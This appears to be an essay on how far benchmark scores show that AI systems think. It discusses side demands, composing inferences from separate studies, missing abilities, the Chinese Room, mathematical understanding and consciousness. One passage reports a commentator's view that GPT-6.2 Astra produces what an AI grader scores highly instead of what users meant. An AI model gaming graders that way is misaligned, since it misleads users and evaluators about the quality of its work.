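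Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, think that researchers often make the opposite mistake to the one Block describes and give language models too little credit. One form of this mistake, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a failed test always means a missing ability, when the model may have failed because of some other demand of the task. For example, a researcher can test a model's grammar by showing it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asking for the number of the better sentence, or by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that the second method often gives better results, because it doesn't require the model to make an explicit judgment about grammar.

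Unequal conditions can also keep a test from measuring the ability it names. In one comparison, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better.

A model may also have too little computation to show what it can do. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations any number of times before answering. It was given a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars, and it had to fill in which items "were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it correctly favoured "glow sticks". In other cases, one process interferes with another. For example, small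 networks trained on clock arithmetic still made mistakes on new sums after they had formed a general method, until further training removed the answers they had memorised.

Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as a side demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under test. A dispute about analogies shows how to apply these conditions. Taylor Webb and colleagues had found that models could solve puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version required counting through the new alphabet, which models of the time did badly.

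Numbering the letters of the scrambled alphabet for the model would help distinguish the two explanations. If counting is the obstacle, the model's performance should recover. If it still fails, counting was not the main problem. Whether a demand is a side demand depends on what the test is claimed to measure. Reading 40 pages is a side demand in a test of whether a model can recognise a contradiction at all, but it is part of the ability being tested when the claim is that the model can check long contracts.

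The other error, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss an ability because the machine exercises it differently from people. A network might learn a method of addition that works for numbers of any length but looks nothing like the one children learn. Millière and Rathkopf would say that this network can add, but that a machine that had only memorised a table of sums could not, since the table would be useless for new cases. They agree with Block about the table, and they add the generality and flexibility of the method as a positive standard, which he did not supply.

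### Giving human tests to machines

Researchers disagree about whether tests written for people can measure anything in a machine. Freiesleben favours starting from human psychology because people who hear that a model "reasons well" will draw the same conclusions as they would about a person. Defining reasoning by its place in a human theory would keep the technical term close to its public meaning. Millière and Rathkopf also accept human abilities as a starting point. They object only to treating those abilities as requirements for every thinking system, and expect researchers to end up with some categories designed for machines.

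Tom Sühr and colleagues called in 2025 for researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests designed for AI instead. Contamination is one reason, since models may have read the published questions and answers of well-known intelligence tests. A test that measures an ability in people can also fail to measure it in a model. A standard test of working memory asks people to repeat a list of digits backwards, which is hard because they hear each digit only once. A language model receives the list as text and can refer back to it at every step, so a perfect score is much weaker evidence that it can hold information in mind.

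A study by Jung and colleagues, described in Reynolds (2026), *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, offers the critics some support. The researchers gave language models attitude questionnaires written for humans, and the scores correlated as psychological theory predicts. For instance, models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But ranking the models by these scores did not reproduce their ranking by behaviour on corresponding tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

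Tests can correlate with one another as expected and still mislead. This is a reason not to rely on those correlations alone, but Freiesleben's full method also requires checking scores against outcomes. The problem is also less worrying for tests of ability than for questionnaires, where a model can claim attitudes that it doesn't act on. Giving the answer that sounds most acceptable isn't enough to solve an unfamiliar logic puzzle.

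### Why good steps can make a bad argument

Even when every test is valid, an argument from test scores to good thinking can fail. Reynolds is concerned with how evaluators join separate studies together. He writes his principle as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁),

which means that having good evidence for each of two inferences doesn't guarantee good evidence for the inference that runs from the start of one to the end of the other.

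He gives a hypothetical example from legal research. In one study, a model answers 90% of questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In another, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own texts. These results do not show that the final memos are reliable, because the first study did not test searching and the second counted only invented citations. If the product overlooks an important case in 20% of requests, both results can be correct while a fifth of the memos are seriously defective. In a similar real case, companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because the tools drew on trusted databases, but a later evaluation found such content in more than 17% of answers from two of them.

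High scores on all four abilities support the claim that a system thinks well only if there is also evidence that the tests measure representation, monitoring, contradiction detection and inference, and that a system with these abilities thinks well about some real problem. These two kinds of evidence may concern different tasks or different systems. For example, the contradiction test might use pairs of sentences, while the real problem involves a 40-page contract. Or researchers may have tested a model alone, while the public uses a product that also searches the web.

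Separate scores also don't show how the abilities work together. Suppose a system scores 90% on each of the four tests, and each ability succeeds as often on real problems that require all four. If the failures all fall on the same problems, all four abilities will succeed on 90% of the problems. If the failures never overlap, the figure is 60%. If they are independent, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Telling these cases apart requires testing all four abilities on the same problems.

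Reynolds describes a subtler failure, in which the studies do match but an average hides how much the catch rate varies by type of error. Suppose several systems write reports, and a review procedure catches 80% of all their errors. Four-fifths of the errors are slips in arithmetic, of which it catches 95%, and the rest are mistaken assumptions, of which it catches only 20%. The system with the best inference score makes only five errors in 100 reports, but four-fifths of them are mistaken assumptions. The procedure will therefore catch only 35% of that system's errors, and about three will survive the review, rather than the one expected from the 80% average.

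Published averages can hide large changes in scores on individual questions. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the average score changed by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions rose or fell by an average of nearly seven points.

More tests of the same kind won't necessarily help. Reynolds draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that the same observations always fit rival generalisations. A system that passes tests of all four abilities may think well in general, or it may be good at short, self-contained questions. Both descriptions fit the results equally well. To choose between them, an assessor has to use problems where they imply different results, such as one where the system must first discover that a document is missing.

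The assessor can also skip the general claim. A firm that wants its contracts checked can run the complete system, including the staff who review the output, on a sample of its own contracts and count the contradictions that get through. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local result takes the place of the argument from benchmark scores but does not confirm it. The result would support using the system on similar contracts, at least until the supplier changes the model.

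## What a list of abilities can leave out

Gaps in a list of abilities matter little to a firm that tests a complete system on its own contracts, but they matter to someone who wants to say how well a machine thinks in general. If representation, monitoring, contradiction detection and inference together define thinking, then having all four is both sufficient for thinking (every system that has them thinks) and necessary for it (every system that thinks has them). Either claim could be false while the other is true.

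### A program with all four abilities

Truth maintenance programs are a good test of whether the listed abilities are enough for thinking. Jon Doyle's *A truth maintenance system* (1979) describes one that records what each conclusion depends on, while a second program, the problem solver, draws the conclusions. Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* explains that the truth maintenance program labels a statement IN if the system currently accepts it and OUT if not, and keeps little other information. A statement can also depend on another one being OUT. "The train will run today" might be IN because the timetable lists the train and "the drivers are on strike" is OUT. If news of a strike arrives, the program relabels the strike statement and everything that depended on it.

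Suppose such a system receives the report of the late train. The problem solver infers an arrival time of 10:30 and registers a contradiction with the reported 11:00. The truth maintenance program traces the contradiction back to the three reported figures. Doyle's program would withdraw one of them, but a programmer could have it announce the contradiction instead.

The programmer could also add a confidence readout. Doyle's references include a 1978 draft from MIT on combining truth maintenance with strength of belief, so researchers were already considering something similar. If the program starts out 90% confident in each figure, treats the figures as independent, and then finds that they can't all be true, its confidence in each should fall to

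(0.9 − 0.9³) / (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 0.63.

It would print 63% beside all three figures, which is close to the best answer a person could give.

The system arguably stores claims, draws inferences, detects contradictions and reports doubt. Someone who accepts the definition can therefore say that the system thinks a little. Dennett and Lycan's picture of a mind built from less and less capable parts makes this easier to believe.

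A critic might say that the system doesn't really have all four abilities. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the names. He recommended using names like "G0034" instead, to see whether the program still seemed impressive. A node called G0034 doesn't obviously represent a train. Doyle later wrote that it is often convenient to call the stored items beliefs, but that the notion is much more general. The monitoring is also limited, because the program calculates its uncertainty from a starting confidence that somebody typed in.

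These are good objections, but an engineer could answer some of them by connecting the program to a station clock and letting it calculate its starting confidence from past reports. The critic could then ask for richer representation or better monitoring, but at some point the critic is adding new abilities to the list under the old names. The most natural complaints about the program are that it can't tell which reports matter, doesn't care whether anyone misses a train, and does nothing until somebody gives it a task, none of which concerns the four abilities.

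### Thinkers who lack one of the four

After a stroke on the right side of the brain, some people can't move their left arm but insist that they can. A patient asked to clap may wave the right hand and say they clapped. Neurologists call this lack of awareness anosognosia. These patients still talk and reason about other things, and nobody concludes that they have stopped thinking. But they may monitor much else correctly, so their condition shows only that a thinker doesn't have to monitor all of its abilities.

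Animals are a harder case for the definition. Jennifer Sutton and Sara Shettleworth reported in 2008 that pigeons could remember a sample and pick it out later but, unlike Hampton's monkeys, showed no sign of knowing when they remembered it. A defender of the definition can say that pigeons remember without thinking, but then needs a reason other than that pigeons fail the definition.

In a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched a screen hide a doll and then saw someone add a second doll behind it. They looked longer when the screen dropped to show one doll than when it showed two. This suggests that they represented the hidden dolls and noticed when the result didn't match what they expected, but it isn't evidence that they tracked their own confidence. They may have that ability in a form nobody has found a way to test.

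Of the four abilities, only representation seems hard to do without, because the other three depend on it. The list therefore works better as a profile of a machine's thinking than as a definition of thinking, but a profile can also mislead if it leaves out something important.

### Learning and lasting memory

A system that never learns will treat its thousandth faulty timetable like its first. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so a program with much built-in skill at chess might have very little intelligence. He designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this efficiency. In the third version, a system must learn how unfamiliar games work by playing them.

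Leading models now learn within a task very well. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. At its highest reasoning setting, it needed 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 public games. The best systems therefore no longer plausibly lack this ability, but a list that omits it would still miss a large difference between them and Doyle's program.

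The four abilities don't include lasting learning, for which GPT-5 scored zero in 2025. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, but he could still hold a conversation and do well on intelligence tests. Thinking at a given moment evidently doesn't require that kind of memory, though a month-long project requires either that memory or very good notes.

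### Judging what is relevant

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified what they called the frame problem, a difficulty for programs that reason about actions in logic. If a robot moves a chair, the chair's position changes but the colour of the walls doesn't, and its program can't infer that the colour stayed the same unless some statement implies it. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need nearly 100,000 statements about what doesn't change. In 1991, Raymond Reiter showed that in many cases about one statement per fact is enough, if it lists everything that could change that fact.

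Philosophers took up a broader version, which is how a thinker finds the few relevant things among everything it knows. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, without considering that the bomb is on the wagon too. A second robot considers the consequences of its actions, but its bomb goes off when it has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant, and is still setting aside thousands of irrelevant ones when its bomb explodes.

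Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that no set of rules could determine what is relevant in a situation, because each rule would need further rules about when to apply it. He thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and practical skills already make some features of a situation matter to them more than others. Language models are evidence against the part about bodies, since they have none but can plan a journey without first considering the colour of the station walls. They learned to do this from examples rather than explicit rules about relevance, however, which Dreyfus could fairly count in his favour.

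Models still misjudge relevance, as when they subtracted the small kiwis from Oliver's total. Research requires a much harder form of this judgment, which Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers considered the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, and could revise their scores after talking. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose reviewers were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general tasks for AI agents, did about as well as chance.

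With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would often score five points above or below 50%, and 60% is just under two standard deviations above chance. If ten models guessed, the best would score at least 60% about a third of the time. The test is too small to rank the models, but the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is harder to explain by chance.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it, which would be a mistake about what is relevant. But a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The researchers' preferences could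 also be wrong, since nobody carried out the research to see which proposal was better.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a leading conference. It compared models' judgments of the proposals with the soundness scores that reviewers had given the papers. According to the project's page, 12 leading models often rated weak proposals as sound. When prompted to be harsher, they mostly made the opposite mistake and rejected sound ones. Such a change raises the threshold for calling a proposal sound but does little to improve the ability to tell good proposals from bad.

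It's debatable whether relevance belongs on the list as a separate ability. Harman thought inference already includes choosing which conclusions are worth drawing. If an assessor defines inference that way, the list already covers relevance, but most tests of inference don't test it because they give the system a short set of premises and a question.

### Goals and other people

In 1979, before Sloman made a similar point, the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that computers "don't give a damn". His argument was about understanding as well as motivation. People follow a story about a betrayal partly by knowing what it is like to have something at stake, so a reader with nothing at stake might miss the point.

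Some neurological patients seem to keep their abilities while losing most of the drive to use them. In the 1980s, Dominique Laplane and colleagues described people with damage deep in the brain who would do nothing for hours and, when asked, reported that their minds were empty. When someone gave them a problem, they could often solve it normally. These cases suggest that the ability to think doesn't require caring, and that a person can have the ability but hardly ever use it. A test that always supplies the problem would not detect how rarely the person thinks without one.

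A thinker who works with others also has to understand them. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is extremely bad at working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would mark highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is one writer's assessment, though he reports that most feedback on the model was negative. If he is right, social understanding can lag far behind problem solving.

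The best argument against adding social understanding to the list is that it may be a combination of other abilities. Working out what a vague request means takes inference, knowledge and a representation of the other person's beliefs. Burnell and colleagues treat social understanding as a composite for this reason, but still score it separately. That seems sensible, because a system could have all the component abilities and still combine them badly. Social understanding matters in a colleague, but people who find others hard to read can also be excellent thinkers, so it is a poor candidate for a definition of thinking.

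### How the parts work together

Car parts can't drive anywhere until they are assembled correctly. Cummins held that the way parts are organised explains much of a complex capacity, so a list that names only the component abilities may leave out what makes them a thinker.

Patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain show what can go wrong when one part of a system lacks information that another part has. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed the left half of one such patient's brain a chicken's claw and the right half a snowy scene. His right hand, which the left half controls, picked a picture of a chicken, and his left hand picked a shovel. When asked about the shovel, he said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Each half had represented its picture and made a sensible choice. But the left half, which also controlled his speech, hadn't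 seen the snow, and he made up a reason for the shovel, apparently without noticing.

Adding "the ability to combine abilities" to the list doesn't help much. A system would then have to combine that ability with the others too, and the list would grow without end, like the Tortoise's premises in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". Organisation is better treated as the way the abilities are connected. An assessor can test it with problems in which one ability has to use another's results. For example, if a system reports 30% confidence in a premise, the assessor can check whether it also becomes less confident in the conclusions it drew from that premise.

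### Understanding and the Chinese Room

John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) is the best-known argument that a machine could do everything right and still understand nothing. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the questions. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing the man lacks, so no computer understands Chinese just because it runs the right program.

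In later versions, Searle stated the argument as three premises. Programs are purely formal, meaning they work on the shapes of symbols. Minds have contents, because their thoughts are about things. Manipulating shapes is not enough by itself to produce contents. He concluded that running a program is not enough to have a mind. The man could also run Doyle's program by hand. So if Searle is right, and a program alone can produce the four abilities, they aren't enough for understanding, and adding other abilities that a program alone can produce wouldn't make them enough.

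The "systems reply" is that the man is only one part of the room, like a single region of a brain, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not know what the symbols mean. Defenders of the reply say the man would now have two systems in his head, and that the English-speaking one can't reliably report what the other understands.

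The amount of computation involved makes intuition even less reliable. Llama 3.1 405B performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each piece of a word it writes, or about 810 billion. At one operation per second, the man would need more than 25,000 years to produce a few letters. Nobody has a good sense of what a process like that would or wouldn't understand. Searle can correctly reply that speed is irrelevant to his premises, but most people accept his third premise because of the story about the man.

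Another reply targets that third premise. On Dretske's and Shea's accounts, a state has content because of how it relates to the world and what its function is. A program with the right history and connections is then more than shapes, so Searle's conclusion about shapes alone doesn't apply to it. Searle considered a version of this reply in which the program controls a robot with cameras, and he said that the cameras only give the man more symbols. The dispute is therefore about whether the right relations to the world can give symbols their meaning. Searle thought that meaning needs the causal powers of a brain, though he allowed that another kind of machine might have them.

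### Solutions that nobody understands

People also use "understanding" to mean a grasp of why something is true, which lets them explain it, simplify it and use the idea elsewhere. This is the sense that matters in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a statement by Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but they call solving problems only "a tool and proxy" for the real goal of "conceptual understanding and insight". In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of solutions will disrupt this process.

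They worry about whether mathematicians will understand the results, and don't claim that the models lack understanding. Their statement is still useful to an assessor because it explains how a good test can stop working. When only people solved famous problems, a solution was strong evidence of understanding because people had no other way to find one. A machine may have another way, so its solution is weaker evidence of understanding.

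The mathematician Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that answers can't be separated from understanding for long. Someone who lacks crucial understanding can't work out which question to ask, so a machine that only supplied answers would be less useful than it seems.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, disagrees about the goal. He thinks mathematicians differ, and that many of them value understanding as a means to solving problems. But he agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the gaps between cubes. The gaps between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are all 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. He found a similar pattern for higher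 powers. This didn't prove the theorem, but it helped him years later when he studied polynomials. A test that recorded only whether he had proved the theorem would have missed what he learned.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before. They already accept proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, that no single person can fully absorb. He may be right that many people will have to interpret an AI's proof together. An assessor can still test a model that has proved a theorem by asking it which assumption the proof depends on most, what happens without that assumption, and where else the main idea applies.

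### Consciousness

A system is conscious, in the most troublesome sense of the word, if there is something it is like to be that system. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers described a "zombie", a being physically identical to a person but without any experience. It would represent, monitor, detect contradictions and infer exactly as the person does. If such a being is possible, consciousness is something beyond the abilities on any list.

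Many philosophers deny that zombies, physical duplicates of people that lack consciousness, are possible. People can seem to imagine water that isn't made of H₂O, although no such water could exist, and they may be making a similar mistake when they imagine zombies. On this view, a complete account of what a brain does would already include its consciousness, although nobody can yet say which part of the account describes it.

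Consciousness may also be unnecessary for some of the four abilities. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual part of the brain, report seeing nothing in part of their field of view but can guess where a light appeared there far better than chance. A state in such a person's brain meets the three conditions for a representation, although the person reports no experience of the light. Assessors can therefore measure representation without knowing whether a machine is conscious, but they can't use the score to determine whether it is.

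### Abilities that people lack

Lists based on human psychology leave out abilities that people don't have. Burnell and colleagues expect researchers to find that AI systems have some cognitive processes that humans lack. Doyle's program already had something like this, because it kept the reason for everything it accepted, whereas people often remember a conclusion long after forgetting why they drew it.

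An ability that no person has can't be necessary for thinking, since people think, but it can still change what a system can do. A company could run a thousand copies of a model on the same contract, each with different instructions, and collect every contradiction that any copy found. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of noticing a particular contradiction, at least one would notice it 99.996% of the time. Someone would still have to sort the real contradictions from the false alarms. A single copy's score, expressed as a percentile among people, wouldn't measure what the copies can find together.

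### What the published lists leave out on purpose

Builders also omit things deliberately, and they disagree about which. The table compares three lists on four items.

| Item | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | a tenth of the total | left out, to be measured separately | no scale |
| Creativity | no entry (producing ideas quickly, under memory retrieval) | left out | a scale of its own |
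| Bodily skill | left out | movement, under generation | two scales |
| Propensities | no entry | left out, to be measured separately | no scale |

Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of abilities because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want it measured for every ability, since a self-driving car must identify a hazard in time to avoid it. They leave out creativity because people disagree about what makes a new idea good, and because the list already covers some of its components, such as switching between ways of thinking. Both reasons are reasonable, but the resulting profile doesn't show whether a system has original ideas.

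Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. They apply this principle inconsistently, since sight and hearing each count for a tenth of their total score, and one of their speed tests measures how quickly and accurately a system moves a mouse pointer. They also exclude economically valuable specialised knowledge, so they warn that their score doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate.

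A propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that more ability is never a disadvantage, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity such as caution. They give the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). An overcautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, although both may be able to work out that the 50% chance is worth the most.

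They therefore replace the single S-shaped curve that Zhou and colleagues used for abilities with the product of two:

P(success) = A × 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−k(u − θ))).

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. k determines how sharply the probability of success falls outside that range, and A scales the curve so that the best value of θ gives a probability of 1. If u is infinite, no amount of the propensity is too much, and the formula becomes the ordinary one for an ability.

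### How to find an omission

An assessor can look for gaps by using the profile to predict how a system will do at real work, then examining where the prediction fails. Suppose the profile predicts that a model will complete 80% of 200 office tasks, but it completes only 65%. On the 120 tasks with detailed instructions, it completes 95, close to the expected 96. On the 80 tasks with vague instructions, it completes only 35 of the expected 64. The profile probably leaves out an ability that vague tasks require, such as working out what people want. The assessor should check this on a fresh set of tasks, because a pattern found by searching through many failures could be due to chance.

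Models that score well on tests can still fall short in real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, though two of them were at the top of Epoch's index of capabilities. The same 凤凰网 article that reports GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score describes early testers who found it almost unusable. One of them, Theo Browne, nevertheless called the model an excellent reviewer that finds problems other models miss. These reports show a gap between scores and usefulness, but explaining it requires a comparison like the one between detailed and vague tasks.

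Romero-Alvarado and colleagues carried out this kind of check for propensities. They pushed models from six families of language models towards or away from propensities such as avoiding risk or answering questions beyond their knowledge. The propensities they measured on one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and combining abilities with propensities gave better predictions than using either alone. However, they deliberately wrote easy questions so that ability would seldom decide the result. Propensities would probably add less to predictions about difficult tasks.

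Test scores can also contain leftover structure. Suppose two tests each correlate at 0.6 with a model's inference score. If inference were all they had in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If they actually correlate at 0.7, the correlation that remains after allowing for inference is

(0.7 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.53.

The tests share something besides the listed abilities, which could be an ability missing from the list or a multiple-choice format. The assessor should change the format and see whether the extra correlation remains.

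Like factor analysis, this method misses abilities that hardly vary among those tested, but comparing very different systems can reveal them. For example, researchers test whether infants and animals know that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a screen, but tests for adults leave this out. In 2019, the Animal-AI Olympics gave AI agents tests borrowed from animal research, including some with hidden food. Comparing two systems that have the same profile but behave differently can also help identify what the profile lacks.

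Lists that people draw up independently can even give a rough estimate of how much everyone has missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. In the same way, if one group lists a abilities, another lists b, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = ab / m.

If two groups list 12 and 10 abilities, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15. The lists contain 14 different abilities between them, so about one is missing from both. The estimate is too low if both groups tend to miss the same abilities, and most published lists come from people who have read much of the same psychology. A list by guide dog trainers or air traffic controllers might be more informative than another by psychologists.

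### Omissions that behaviour can't reveal

None of these methods would detect a missing item that makes no difference to behaviour. A philosophical zombie would produce the same scores, leftover correlations and failures at work as its conscious twin. Searle's Chinese room would answer every question in Chinese as well as a native speaker. The methods also couldn't show whether a machine cares about the outcome, if caring means having a feeling and not just working persistently towards a goal.

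An assessor who looks inside the machine can find some of what behaviour conceals, such as a lookup table like Block's. Consciousness is harder to assess because the assessor must first know what to look for. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew 14 "indicator properties" from scientific theories of consciousness, which researchers can look for in the design of an AI system. But the theories disagree, and scientists developed them largely by comparing people's brain activity with their reports of what they experienced. A language model can produce the same reports because it learned from text people wrote about their experience, so researchers can't use its reports in the same way to check whether a theory is true of machines.
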